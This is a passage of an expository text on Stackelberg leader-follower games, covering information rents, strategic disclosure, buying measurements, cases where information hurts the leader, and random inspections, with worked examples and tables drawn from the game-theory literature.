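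To keep the follower in the game in every state, the leader has to leave him some of the gains, which economists call an information rent. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) has a Gaussian example in which the size of this rent can be computed. An agent values a quantity q at aq − q²/2, where a is uniform between 1 and 2 and only he knows it. The principal gains θq plus whatever he pays her, and θ has mean zero. If she knows a, she chooses q = a + θ̂, where θ̂ is her estimate of θ. If she does not, and he can walk away with nothing after learning a, the same envelope argument gives q = 2a − 2 + θ̂. She reduces the quantity for every agent except the one with a = 2, because a larger quantity for one agent raises the rent she must leave to every agent with a higher a.

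Not knowing a lowers the leader's expected payoff by 1/2, of which 1/3 is the rent and 1/6 is surplus lost through the smaller quantities. This loss does not depend on how well she estimates θ, so better evidence about the state is valuable to her but does not reduce the loss. To reduce it, she would need evidence about a, either from measuring it or from the agent's disclosure.

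## Asking the follower or paying to measure the state

Velicheti and colleagues compare two ways for a leader who does not know θ to learn about it before she announces her policy. She can ask the follower, who commits in advance to sending her θ plus Gaussian noise and chooses how noisy the signal will be. Or she can buy a measurement of the same form and choose the noise herself, at a price that rises with accuracy. Either way, she gets an estimate z₁ and a smaller remaining variance, then announces the mean-feedback policy with z₁ in place of z₀.

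Each unit of variance the leader removes saves her D, which is the extra cost of not knowing θ (from the previous section) divided by σ². D is 0.154 at β = 0.5, 0.1 at β = 1 and 0.54 at β = 2. She wants the information except at β = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732, where D is zero, but the follower may not want to give it to her.

### What the follower tells her

The mean-feedback policy has the form u = av + bz₁, with

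a = (1 − β)/β, b = (β² + 2β − 2)/(β(3β + 2)).

Under this policy, a follower who knows θ can get his cost down to β²(θ − bz₁)²/(1 + β²). To average this over θ and the signal, note that E[θz₁] = E[z₁²], because z₁ is the mean of θ given what the leader has seen. His expected cost is therefore

β²/(1 + β²) × (E[θ²] − b(2 − b) E[z₁²]).

The signal affects only E[z₁²], which equals z₀² plus the variance that the signal removes. The follower's cost is linear in that variance, so he reveals either everything or nothing. Since b is always below 1, the sign of b decides which. He reveals everything if β² + 2β is above 2, and nothing if it is below. Velicheti and colleagues show that the sign changes somewhere as β grows, and this condition puts the change at exactly β = √3 − 1.

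The table gives both players' costs as multiples of σ². The mean adds the same amount whether he speaks or not.

| β | His cost if silent | His cost if he reveals θ | Her cost if he is silent | Her cost if he reveals θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.408 | 0.440 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.313 | 1.040 | 0.500 |

The threshold matches the point where the leader loses nothing by not knowing the state, because b is zero there. Her policy then does not depend on her estimate, so her beliefs matter to neither player. At β = 2 the policy is u = 0.375z₁ − 0.5v. A higher estimate makes the company generate more whatever the customer does, so a company that knows θ generates more on the evenings when he most needs it. At β = 0.5 the policy is u = v − 0.43z₁. The company matches the customer's cuts only above a quota of 0.43z₁, and a company that knows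 θ raises the quota on those same evenings.

The result also holds for signals other than θ plus Gaussian noise. In *A Theory of Multidimensional Information Disclosure*, Tamura (2012) studies a sender whose expected payoff is quadratic in the receivers' estimate. He proves that if the state is a single number, either full disclosure or no disclosure is best among all possible signals, including random and nonlinear ones.

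### Why he has to commit

The follower's cost is proportional to (z₁ − θ/b)², so, as Güçlü and colleagues point out, he would like the leader's estimate to be θ/b. This is 5θ at β = 1 and −2.3θ at β = 0.5. If he could choose his message after seeing θ, he would exaggerate fivefold at β = 1, and she would have no reason to believe him. He tells the truth only because he has to commit to the signal before he knows θ.

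Tamura admits that commitment is a strong assumption but defends it for cases in which others can later check the sender's information, such as survey data or experts' reports, because a broken promise would then damage the sender's reputation or lead to legal action. A customer who lets the company read his meter has in effect made such a commitment. The leader can also check reports at random, which a later section covers.

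The follower's choice stays the same even if the leader makes fairly large errors in interpreting his signal. Massicot and Langbort (2022), in *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)*, consider a sender who wants the receiver's estimate to be k times the state. If she applies Bayes' rule correctly, he reveals everything when k is above 1/2 and nothing when it is below. They then let her estimate be wrong by up to ε and assume he plans for the worst error. With k = 1/b, their formula implies that for every β above 0.732 he still prefers full disclosure to silence as long as ε is below about 1.25 standard deviations of θ. For large errors, they find that he does better with a nonlinear signal that reveals the state only when it is far from its mean.

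### What she would do if he said nothing

So far the leader has used mean feedback whether or not the follower revealed anything. Suppose instead that z₀ = 0, that he can reveal either θ or nothing, and that she uses her best affine rule if he reveals nothing. At β = 0.5 he still reveals nothing. At β = 1 he still reveals θ, but this lowers his cost by only 0.020σ² instead of 0.18σ². At β = 2 his cost is 0.299σ² if he reveals nothing and 0.313σ² if he reveals θ, so he now reveals nothing.

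The leader's cost at β = 2 is then 0.627σ². If she had committed to mean feedback before he chose his signal, his cost from silence would have been 0.8σ², so he would have told her θ and her cost would have been 0.5σ². She gains by committing to a worse rule for the case in which she learns nothing. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* mentions a similar general result, that a principal who designs incentives and disclosure in sequence may miss the best combination.

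This matters less if the mean is large. With z₀ = 10 and σ² = 4, the best affine rule at β = 2 is close to mean feedback, and the follower reveals θ under either rule.

### Buying a measurement

Velicheti and colleagues price a measurement in proportion to the entropy it would remove from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a Gaussian it is half the logarithm of the variance plus a constant. A measurement with precision q has noise of variance 1/q and would cut a variance of 1 to 1/(1 + q), so it costs (p/2) ln(1 + q), where p is the price coefficient.

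The leader's own variance falls from σ² to σ²/(1 + σ²q). She therefore chooses q to minimise

Dσ²/(1 + σ²q) + (p/2) ln(1 + q).

Velicheti and colleagues plot this kind of cost and do not solve for the optimum, but setting the derivative to zero gives a quadratic equation:

pσ⁴q² + 2σ²(p − Dσ²)q + p − 2Dσ⁴ = 0.

For example, let σ² = 4, β = 1 and p = 0.1. The equation becomes 1.6q² − 2.4q − 3.1 = 0, and its positive root is q = 2.33. The measurement leaves a variance of 0.39. The leader pays 0.060 for it and loses another 0.039 from the remaining uncertainty, for a total of 0.099. Without the measurement, she would lose 0.4. If p doubles to 0.2, she buys a precision of 1.25.

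Starting from zero, a small amount of precision saves her Dσ⁴ per unit and costs p/2 per unit. If σ² is at least 1/2, she therefore buys none when p is at least 2Dσ⁴, which is 3.2 in the example.

A leader who starts out fairly sure of θ instead buys either a lot of precision or none. An extra unit of precision costs p/(2(1 + q)), which falls quickly as q grows, while its benefit falls slowly when σ² is small. With σ² = 0.1 and D = 0.1, the first unit on its own is worth buying only if p is below 0.002, but she buys at any price up to about 0.0044. At p = 0.004 she buys a precision of 28, which removes about three quarters of her variance.

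This happens because the price is based on a fixed distribution and not on her belief. If she paid for the entropy removed from her belief, she would buy information until the remaining variance was p/(2D), and would buy none if the variance was already lower.

### Comparing the two routes

Velicheti and colleagues compare the routes at z₀ = 1 and σ² = 4. The table gives the leader's expected cost, including what she pays, at p = 0.1.

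| What the leader does | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learns nothing, uses mean feedback | 2.05 | 2.40 |
| Asks the follower | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| Buys a measurement | 1.54 | 2.10 |
| Learns nothing, uses the best affine rule | 1.48 | 2.05 |
| Knows θ | 1.43 | 2.00 |

At β = 1 the leader should ask the follower, because he tells her everything for free. At β = 0.5 he tells her nothing, so she should buy a measurement, which saves her 0.50 and raises his cost by 0.78.

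The fourth row changes the advice at β = 0.5, because switching to the best affine rule costs nothing and helps the leader more than the measurement does. Once she has switched, even perfect knowledge of θ would save her only 0.05.

### A game with no restriction on the leader's rule

Velicheti and colleagues also study asking the follower and paying to measure the state in games with two states and two actions per player, where they can compute the leader's best rule among all rules. For any fixed rule, her expected cost is linear in the probability she assigns to θ₁. At each belief she picks the rule with the lowest expected cost, so her optimal cost is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave in her belief. A signal can change her belief but leaves it the same on average, so by concavity it never raises her expected cost.

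In one of their examples, the leader's costs are almost the same as in the matrix game of the previous section. Her cost is 1 if the follower plays his second action and she responds correctly for the state, and about 5 otherwise. The probability of θ₁ is now 0.75. Without more information, she uses the rule that suits θ₁, and her expected cost is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The follower's cost is 2 in both states.

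If the leader knew that the state was θ₂, she would use a rule under which the follower's cost is only 1. He therefore commits to revealing the state, which lowers his expected cost from 2 to 1.75 and hers from 2 to 1. If the probability of θ₁ is below one half, she already uses a rule that gives him a cost of 2 in θ₁ and 1 in θ₂, so he gains nothing by revealing it.

They report a total cost of 1.88 for a leader who buys a signal at a price coefficient of 2. Recalculating with their price formula gives a smaller saving, because her best purchase brings the total only to 1.99 if entropy is in bits, or 1.91 with natural logarithms. By all three figures, buying a signal is slightly better than doing nothing and much worse than asking the follower.

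In the matrix game from the previous section, the follower never sends the leader a signal. His cost is a V-shaped function of her belief, with its lowest point at one half, so no signal can lower it on average.

These calculations use the model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009), which derives the conditions under which a sender gains by choosing what a receiver learns. If the follower's cost is plotted against the leader's belief, the lowest expected cost he can reach is the height, at the initial belief, of the highest convex curve that lies nowhere above the plot. In the scalar example, the part of his cost that the signal can change is a parabola in her estimate. When b is positive, the parabola curves downwards, so he wants to spread her estimates as widely as possible.

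### When the state is a vector

With several state variables, the follower may want to reveal some things and hide others. His expected cost is then a constant plus tr(VS), where S is the covariance matrix of the leader's estimate and V is a symmetric matrix that depends on both players' costs. If the state has covariance Σ, he can choose any S between 0 and Σ, in the sense that both S and Σ − S must be positive semidefinite. Tamura, who works with payoffs instead of costs, solves this problem for a Gaussian state. For a follower who minimises cost, the method is:

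1. Compute W = Σ^½ V Σ^½.
2. Find the eigenvectors of W that have negative eigenvalues.
3. Reveal the corresponding linear combinations of Σ^(−½)θ, without noise, and nothing else.

Suppose the company deals with the same customer in two regions, with β = 1 in the first and β = 0.5 in the second. The shortfalls θ₁ and θ₂ each have variance 1. Each unit of variance that the company learns about θ₁ saves the customer 0.18, and each unit it learns about θ₂ costs him 0.208. If the shortfalls are independent, he reveals θ₁ and hides θ₂.

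If θ₁ and θ₂ have correlation 0.5, revealing θ₁ also reveals a quarter of the variance of θ₂ to the company, and he saves only 0.128. Revealing just θ₁ − 0.29θ₂ saves him 0.154, because it reveals 92% of the variance of θ₁ but only 6% of the variance of θ₂.

*Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (2026) reduces a similar problem to Tamura's. Its sender wants the receiver's estimate of a vector θ to be Aθ, and his matrix V is I − A − Aᵀ. With a single state variable and A = 1/b, V is 1 − 2/b. Because b is always less than 2, V is negative when b is positive, which gives the same threshold.

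The Gaussian assumption matters more with several state variables than with one. In an example of Tamura's with two independent, uniformly distributed variables, the best linear signal gains the sender 0.1327, while the upper bound is 0.1348. Massicot and Langbort show that linear signals can always reach the bound only if the distribution, scaled to have an identity covariance matrix, is unchanged by any rotation. For other distributions, *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction* (2021) proves that the sender should still project the state onto a lower-dimensional set, but the projection may be nonlinear, for instance onto a curve in the plane.

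The solution is similar when the leader buys measurements of a vector and pays for the entropy removed from her own belief. Suppose the two shortfalls are independent, with variances 4 and 1, and p = 0.4. The formula p/(2D) gives target variances of 2 for θ₁ and 1.3 for θ₂. She therefore buys a measurement that halves the variance of θ₁ and buys none of θ₂, whose variance is already below its target. Engineers call this solution water-filling. *Semantic Rate Distortion and Posterior Design* (2026) finds solutions of this type for a strategic sender whose message can carry only a limited amount of information.

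### Asking several people

The leader may be able to ask more than one person. In *Value of Information in Games with Multiple Strategic Information Providers*, Velicheti, Bastopcu and Başar (2023) consider several senders who all know the state and commit to their signals at the same time. Each sender can add to what the others reveal but cannot reduce it. So if the state is a single number, the leader learns it exactly as long as at least one sender gains from disclosure.

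In one of the paper's examples with a vector state, the receiver wants to estimate z. One sender wants her estimate to equal z + θ_A, and the other wants it to equal z + θ_B. Suppose z, θ_A and θ_B are independent with variance 1. If only the first sender is present, he reveals z + 0.62θ_A, and 0.276 of the variance of z remains. With both senders present, the paper's procedure gives an equilibrium in which the second sender adds a signal of his own and the remaining variance falls to 0.103. If the two senders acted together to minimise the sum of their costs, 0.211 would remain, so the receiver is better off when they compete.

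However, the equilibrium is not unique. Full disclosure by everyone is always an equilibrium, even if every sender would prefer silence, because if one sender reveals the state, nothing the others do makes a difference. A leader who asks several followers with similar interests may therefore learn everything or nothing, depending on what each expects the others to do.

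## When learning the state makes the leader worse off

In the previous section, extra information about θ never raised the leader's cost unless she overpaid for it. If she is offered an extra reading y, she can ignore it and announce the rule she would have used without it. The follower then faces the same rule with the same information, so he acts as before and her cost is unchanged. Her best rule with y available must therefore do at least as well. Papavassilopoulos and Tu prove this for a leader who acts first, and the same argument works when she reacts to v. They add that the follower has no such guarantee.

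The argument has three premises:

1. The leader commits to her rule before the reading arrives.
2. The follower knows the rule and believes it.
3. Her reading does not change what he knows about the state.

Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples of games in which information helps everyone, only the player who receives it, only the other player, or nobody. *Value of information in noncooperative games* proves that in almost every game, some small change in information hurts a given player, unless the allowed changes are restricted.

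### She cannot commit

In the scalar example with β = −0.2, the leader gains from the follower's effort, perhaps because the customer's cuts also relieve a strained power line. Let θ have mean zero and variance σ². The customer knows θ, both players choose at the same time, and neither can commit. The natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player would gain by changing only their own.

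If the company does not know θ, it plays u = 0, its best guess. The customer closes half the gap, v = θ/2, and the company's expected cost is

(1 + β)σ²/4 = 0.200σ².

Now suppose the company learns θ and the customer knows this. Its first-order condition is θ − u − v = 2u, and his is θ − u − v = v. Together they give u = θ/5 and v = 2θ/5, and the company's expected cost is

(6 + 4β)σ²/25 = 0.208σ².

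So learning θ raises the company's expected cost by 0.008σ². The company now does some of the work, so the customer does less. The gap and the company's own effort together cost it 0.24σ² instead of 0.25σ², but its benefit from the customer's effort falls from 0.05σ² to 0.032σ². The customer's expected cost falls from 0.5σ² to 0.32σ².

The company is worse off because he knows it is informed. If it learned θ secretly, he would still play θ/2, the company would play θ/6, and its cost would fall to 0.117σ². The company cannot undo the harm by promising to stay at u = 0, because if he believed the promise and played θ/2, it would again prefer θ/6.

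In this game, learning θ is worth (1 + 9β)σ²/100 to the leader for any β, so it makes her worse off when β is below −1/9. At β = −0.2, if she could commit to a plain action for each θ, she would play θ/11 and her cost would be 0.182σ². Learning θ would then save her 0.018σ².

### He cannot see the rule

A commitment that the follower cannot see does not help the leader here. Suppose she binds herself to a function u(θ) and he has to guess what it is. If he guesses u = 0, she does better to choose u = θ/6, and he can work this out. His guess is right only if it is her best reply to his response to that guess, which again gives u = θ/5 and v = 2θ/5. The assumption that he knows the rule therefore matters as much as the assumption that she is bound by it.

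### Better information in simultaneous games

Basar and Ho asked in 1974 how Nash costs change when one player's reading becomes less noisy. In their linear-quadratic-Gaussian model, each player's cost includes the gap, possibly with different weights for the two players, and that player's own effort. Their model is the scalar example with β = 0 and noisy readings for both players, up to the sign of θ.

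They solve it by turning the game into a team problem. When moves are simultaneous, a player's choice does not change if one adds a term to her cost that depends only on the other player's action. In the scalar example one can therefore replace βv² by v² in the leader's cost and add 2u² to the follower's. Both then minimise

(θ − u − v)² + 2u² + v²,

which has a unique solution, affine in the readings. The equilibrium actions above are accordingly the same for every β, which only determines how much the leader minds the follower's response.

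In Basar and Ho's model, less noise in either player's measurement lowers both players' costs. If the players have equal weights, the better-informed player has the higher cost because he does more of the work, which Basar and Ho call the "odd couple" effect. In their duopoly model, by contrast, better information raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's.

So in either model, no player loses when their own reading becomes more accurate, but other kinds of information can hurt. In an example from Papavassilopoulos and Tu, both players have the same weights. She sees θ + w′ and he sees θ + w, where θ, w and w′ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The table gives the costs when she alone learns something more, all computed from the two first-order conditions.

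| What she learns | Her cost | His cost | His effort per unit of his reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.200 |
| A second reading with independent noise | 0.479 | 0.434 | 0.182 |
| His reading | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.167 |
| θ − w − w′ | 0.353 | 0.270 | 0.200 |

Seeing the follower's reading hurts the leader, as Ho, Blau and Başar found. He knows the reading and knows that she will act on it, so he can cut back further than when she has a second reading of her own. In the last row, she gets an artificial signal that is uncorrelated with both original readings. He can predict nothing about it, so his policy stays the same and she keeps the whole gain. Papavassilopoulos and Tu prove the general result that new information uncorrelated with both players' readings never hurts the player who gets it.

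Information can also hurt everyone. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2022) gives an example in which each side wants its action to be close both to an unknown number x, uniform between 0 and 1, and to the other side's action, but has a cost of at least 2 if the other side chooses x exactly. If nobody knows x, both sides play 1/2 and each has an expected cost of 1/6. If both know x, both play it and each has a cost of 2. The paper contrasts this with zero-sum games, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. More information never hurts a side in those games, although the proof cannot rely on the side ignoring the extra information, because the opponent need not believe that she does.

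### The follower learns too

A leader who can commit to a rule that the follower sees may still lose from a reading of the state if the follower gets it too. In the scalar example, a leader who acts first loses from a public forecast of θ when β is above 7, because the follower uses the forecast even if she ignores it, and she dislikes his effort enough to be worse off. The loss disappears if she can react to v.

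### Acting first on private information

A leader who acts first is committed to her action, but not necessarily to a rule chosen before she got her reading. The difference matters when the follower can work out her reading from her action. *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987) studies this with two firms that choose quantities u and v. The price is θ − u − v, and production is free. The cost each firm minimizes is minus its profit, but this example is easier to follow in terms of profits. Each firm has its own noisy reading of θ. The leader chooses u after seeing hers, and the follower sees u before choosing v.

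A high output u from the leader suggests that demand is high, so the follower produces more, which lowers the price. The leader therefore cuts her output to make demand look low. This does not fool the follower, because he expects the cut and can still infer her reading of demand.

Nakamura (2014), in *One-Leader and Multiple-Follower Stackelberg Games with Private Information*, gives formulas for a single integrated market. Let z₁ be the leader's estimate of θ, and let ρ be its precision (one over its remaining variance) divided by the precision of an estimate based on both readings. If s is the follower's own reading, then his estimate after he has inferred z₁ is ρz₁ + (1 − ρ)s. With one follower, the linear equilibrium is

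u = (1 − ρ)z₁/2

v = (1 − ρ)s/2 + (3ρ − 1)u/(2(1 − ρ)).

If he saw her reading directly, she would produce z₁/2, so the factor 1 − ρ is her cutback. Her expected profit is

(1 − ρ²)(z₀² + Var z₁)/8.

For example, let z₀ = 10, σ² = 4 and the noise in both readings have variance 1. Then ρ = 5/9.

| Her reading | Her expected profit |
|---|---|
| She has none | 12.50 |
| She has one and he does not realise it | 13.08 |
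| He sees it too | 12.90 |
| He infers it from her output | 8.92 |

On average the leader produces 2.2 units instead of 5. Her reading of the state lowers her profit by 29% and raises the follower's from 7.05 to 15.70. *Information leakage and Stackelberg leadership in Cournot competition* separates two harms to the leader: the follower learns what she knows, and she gives up profit to influence what he infers. Here the first lowers her profit by only 0.18 and the second by 3.98.

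Commitment would remove the second harm. If she could commit to u = z₁/2 before seeing her reading, he would still infer the reading, but she would earn 12.90. Without that commitment, he knows that she would produce less than z₁/2 after seeing her reading.

A more precise reading makes her worse off. If its noise variance is 0.1 instead of 1, her profit is 2.2. Even a reading that is almost pure noise leaves her with 12.0 instead of 12.5, because he still treats any change in her output as information about demand. *Stackelberg versus Cournot oligopoly with private information* (Cumbul, 2021) notes a related discontinuity. As both firms' readings become perfect at the same rate, ρ approaches 1/2 and the leader's profit approaches 3θ²/32, not the θ²/8 she would earn if both firms knew θ.

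The follower's output rises with the leader's when ρ is above 1/3. He then produces more than she does on average and earns more. This always happens when the two readings are equally precise, because ρ is then above 1/2.

### When the leader alone is informed

The linear equilibrium needs a follower with some information of his own. As his reading becomes worthless, ρ approaches 1 and the leader's output approaches zero, whatever she has seen. At ρ = 1 no linear equilibrium exists. To check this, suppose she uses u = c + kz₁ with k not zero. He infers z₁ = (u − c)/k and produces (z₁ − u)/2. Her profit is then

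u(z₁ − u/2 − (u − c)/(2k)),

and her best output rises by k/(k + 1) for each unit of z₁. For him to be right, this has to equal k, which is possible only if k = 0. A constant output fails too when θ is Gaussian, because a leader with a high enough estimate would gain by producing more, whatever he then concluded.

There is a nonlinear equilibrium if demand has a highest possible level. Janssen and Maasland (1997), in *On the Unique D1 Equilibrium in the Stackelberg Model with Asymmetric Information*, let the leader know θ exactly and the follower know only that it lies between two bounds, the upper one being θ_H. After an unexpected output, he has to believe in the demand levels at which the leader would gain most readily from choosing it. Only one equilibrium then survives. It reveals θ, and the leader's output solves

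θ = 2u(1 + ln(θ_H/(2u))).

With θ = 10 and θ_H = 14, she produces 2.43 and he produces 3.79. She earns 9.2 and he earns 14.3. If he had known θ, she would have earned 12.5 and he would have earned 6.25. She earns less than he does whenever θ is below 0.91θ_H.

This equilibrium does not extend to a Gaussian state. If θ_H were 100, a leader who saw θ = 10 would produce only 1.02, and that output would tend to zero as θ_H rose. Each solution of the equation for her output covers demand only up to some finite level.

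### A test before using a formula

Before using a value-of-information formula, the reader can ask:

1. **Does the leader fix her rule before the reading arrives?** If not, her announcement or her action may reveal the reading. This is harmless if the follower already knows everything it could tell him, as he did when she asked him about θ or bought a measurement.
2. **Does he see the rule and believe it?** If not, treat her as uncommitted.
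3. **Does he know only what he would have known without her reading?** If he receives it too, the formula for a shared signal applies only if she can reach the leader-optimal outcome both before and after.

If the answer to all three is yes, the information cannot hurt her, and the right formula depends on whether information is nested and which rules she may announce. If any answer is no, the information still cannot hurt her as long as his policy stays the same when she learns more. Otherwise, one has to solve the game with and without the reading and subtract the costs. In the simultaneous game with β = −0.2, for example, the variance-reduction formula for a private signal gives a gain of σ²/3, but the leader loses 0.008σ².

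## When the follower's action or cost is imperfectly known

The gain (1 − β)/β works because the leader sees the follower's action exactly and knows his cost of effort. In practice she may lack either piece of information. The example with θ = 7 and β = 0.5 shows how much each gap in her knowledge raises her cost. In this example, both players know θ, the plan is u = 1 and v = 4, the gain is 1, and the leader's cost is 14. If she acted first with her best fixed action, her cost would be 15.5.

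### Inspecting at random

Suppose the company inspects the customer's action with probability p, and he cannot tell beforehand whether it will. If it inspects, it plays u* + Q(v − v*), and otherwise it plays u*. One more unit of effort from him closes the gap by 1 + pQ units on average. He therefore stops at the plan if (1 + pQ)β = 1, which gives

Q = (1 − β)/(βp).

This is the old gain divided by the probability of an inspection. The follower's expected cost is strictly convex in v, so the plan is his only best choice, and the leader's cost stays at 14 however rarely she inspects. The formula uses the probability that he believes. If he thinks inspections are rarer than they are, he will do less than planned.

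When she inspects rarely, she must react strongly, so his mistakes add more to her cost. An error e in his action adds (3.5 + 3/p)e² to her expected cost, which is 6.5e² if she always looks (p = 1) and 33.5e² if she looks one time in ten (p = 0.1). Her ability to punish him may also be limited. If the company cannot push its generation below zero, its harshest response after an inspection is u = 0. His lowest expected cost from departing from the plan is then 18 + 7p − 0.5p², compared with 20 for complying, so the plan fails under any policy when p is below about 0.29.

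The method also fails if the follower knows when she is inspecting. On evenings without an inspection he would take her action as given, and her best option would be to act first. Her expected cost would be 14p + 15.5(1 − p), which is about 15.3 at p = 0.1.

### Checking reports at random

The same device can make the follower tell the truth about the state. Suppose that only the customer sees θ and that he sends the company a report m. With probability p, the company finds out both θ and v. If it finds out nothing, it plays the planned action for a shortfall of m, which is κm with κ = β/(3β + 2). If it finds out both, it plays

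u*(θ) + Q(v − v*(θ)) − ((1 − p)/p) κ(m − θ),

with the gain Q from above. Overstating θ by one unit raises u by κ when the company learns nothing and lowers it by (1 − p)κ/p when it learns the truth. The average effect is zero. Since he dislikes variation in the gap, honesty is strictly better.

At β = 0.5 and p = 0.1, overstating θ by 7 gets him one more unit of generation nine times out of ten and nine fewer the tenth time. If he keeps v at the plan, the expected squared gap rises from 4 to 13. The leader therefore reaches her informed cost, although she learns θ herself only one time in ten. Without checks, she could not do this under any rule at β = 0.5.

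Sanjari and colleagues prove a general version for games with noisy readings. The leader sees the follower's reading and his action through two random channels, and her policy has a separate gain for each kind of departure. They assume that:

- the follower's cost is strictly convex, smooth and grows without bound as the actions grow
- the leader sees his reading and his action together with positive probability
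- her planned action is affine in his report
- his expected gradient with respect to u is nonzero at the plan
- she knows his cost and all the probabilities exactly, and he never sees whether the channels are working

To compute the two gains, one has to set the follower's marginal benefit from a false report and his marginal benefit from a different action to zero separately. The paper's worked examples set only their sum to zero, which does not guarantee honest reports.

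### A meter with random errors

Now suppose the leader always sees v, but with an error of mean zero and variance δ². Under an affine policy, her action becomes u* + Q(v − v*) plus Q times the error. The error raises the follower's expected cost by Q²δ², which does not depend on v, so he still plays v*. It raises the leader's expected cost by 3Q²δ², of which Q²δ² comes from the gap and 2Q²δ² from her effort.

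This loss occurs even though the follower complies. The leader knows that he has played v*, so any difference between the meter reading and v* must be an error. She has to react to it anyway, because otherwise he would have no reason to comply.

The best gain is now a compromise between influencing him and reacting to errors. With the best constant for each gain, her expected cost is

2θ²(1 + βk²)/(1 + βk² + 2(1 + k)²) + 3(k − 1)²δ²,

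where k = 1 + Q.

| Standard deviation of the error | Best gain | Cost with the best gain | Cost with a gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14.00 | 14.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 14.41 | 14.75 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 14.82 | 17.00 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 15.19 | 26.00 |

If the standard deviation of the meter's error is above 0.7, a leader who keeps the gain of 1 does worse than one who acts first and ignores the meter. Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 saves her 0.41, although she learns nothing from the reading that she did not already expect.

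In theory, the leader could do better than any affine policy by threatening an enormous punishment for extreme readings. Gaussian errors are so rarely very large that such a reading is strong evidence that the follower has departed from the plan. But the punishment also hurts her when a meter error triggers it. With a standard deviation of 1, using the threat to hold him at 4 does better than the best affine policy only if the trigger lies more than 14 standard deviations below the plan. The threatened cut in generation would then have to exceed 10²³ units.

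### An unknown weight on the follower's effort

The leader may see v perfectly but misjudge how much the follower minds his effort. Let his true cost be (θ − u − v)² + ρv², while she uses the gain for ρ = 1. He then plays

v = v*(1 + β²)/(1 + ρβ²).

The follower does too little if his effort costs him more than the leader thinks, and too much if it costs him less. If she knew ρ, she would use the gain ρ/β − 1, and her cost would be 14 for any ρ.

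| True weight ρ | His action under her policy | Her cost | Her cost if she fixes u = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.44 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.64 | 14.9 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 16.9 | 19.8 |

The last column is for a leader who acts first and fixes the action that is best for ρ = 1. Reacting to v protects the leader against a follower who strongly dislikes effort. When he dislikes it only slightly, she is better off with the fixed action, because he already does nearly what she wants and her reaction policy pushes him past it.

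Earlier, the follower's cost function did not affect the value of learning θ. Learning his cost function has a separate value to the leader, equal to the difference between her cost in the third column and 14.

### Designing a gain that tolerates the wrong cost

When the leader has a private reading y, many gains achieve the same plan, and she can pick one that also tolerates mistakes about the follower's cost. In the 1980s, Cansever and Başar treated this as a minimum-sensitivity problem. The follower's cost depends on a parameter α, and the leader has only an estimate of it. Among the gains that achieve her plan when α equals the estimate, she looks for one that makes the derivative of his response with respect to α zero at that value.

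Sanjari and colleagues adapt this approach to random inspections. They return to the example in which θ has mean 1 and the follower wants the total u + v + θ to equal 2, but now his target is α, which the leader can only estimate to be 2. Her cost is (u² + (u + v + θ)²)/3, and his is ½v² + ½(α − u − v − θ)². The readings s and s′ are the usual ones, with every variance equal to 1. Suppose she always sees his action.

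One more unit of v changes the total by 1 + Q. If Q averages −1 given s, his effort leaves the total unchanged on average, and the total he would like no longer affects his choice. She still has to motivate him, and she can do so by letting the gain vary with her surprise y = s′ − (s + 1)/2. The gain

Q = −1 + 2(s + 1)y

makes him follow the plan for every α. (The first-order condition printed in the paper has a reversed sign, so this gain differs from the printed one.) Her cost is 0.139 whatever α is. With the simpler gain −(s + 5)/4, which does not use y, her cost is also 0.139 if α is 2, but it rises to 0.181 if α is really 1.5.

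The insensitive gain leaves the leader more exposed to the follower's mistakes. At s = 1, an error e in his action adds 16.3e² to her cost under the insensitive gain and 0.83e² under the simple one. The insensitive gain is therefore the better choice only if she is more worried about misjudging α than about his mistakes.

No gain can do the same for an unknown weight ρ, because a change in ρ shifts his marginal cost of effort by an amount that does not depend on how she reacts. The theorem of Sanjari and colleagues excludes this case. She can still reduce her loss by reacting more steeply. At ρ = 1.5, inspecting one time in ten with a gain of 10 lowers her loss from 0.86 to 0.64, because here too he loses more from any departure.

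Sanjari and colleagues also consider a leader who has the wrong model of both the follower's cost and the probability distributions. They prove that as her model approaches the true one, her cost approaches what she could achieve with the true model. But they assume bounded costs, which rules out quadratic costs with a Gaussian state. They also assume that the follower's responses converge, and they leave the conditions for this to future work. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence. In the scalar example the loss can be computed directly, and for small errors in ρ it grows with the square of the error.

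### Learning the cost from repeated play

If the leader and the follower meet repeatedly, she can learn his cost from what he does. In the scalar example, if ρ is the only unknown and he plays exactly, one round is enough. When she sees him play 3.64 instead of 4, she can work out that ρ is 1.5 and use a gain of 2 from then on.

With more unknowns, the leader has to vary her policy. The household in the first section valued its next kilowatt-hour at 0.1 × (400 − v) cents. A company that does not know this can charge 10 cents and see the household use 300 kilowatt-hours, then charge 20 cents and see it use 200, and draw the line through the two points. A company that always charges what it currently thinks is the best price learns about only one point. To find the line, it has to try prices that it believes are wrong, and each trial costs it something.

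*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* works out how often to do this when several agents play a game among themselves and the leader influences them with payments. Each agent pays a charge that is affine in his own action. Its slope is minus his marginal cost at the target, so he has no reason to move away from the target. Any other convex charge that achieves the target lies above this line, so the affine charge takes the least from him whatever action he chooses.

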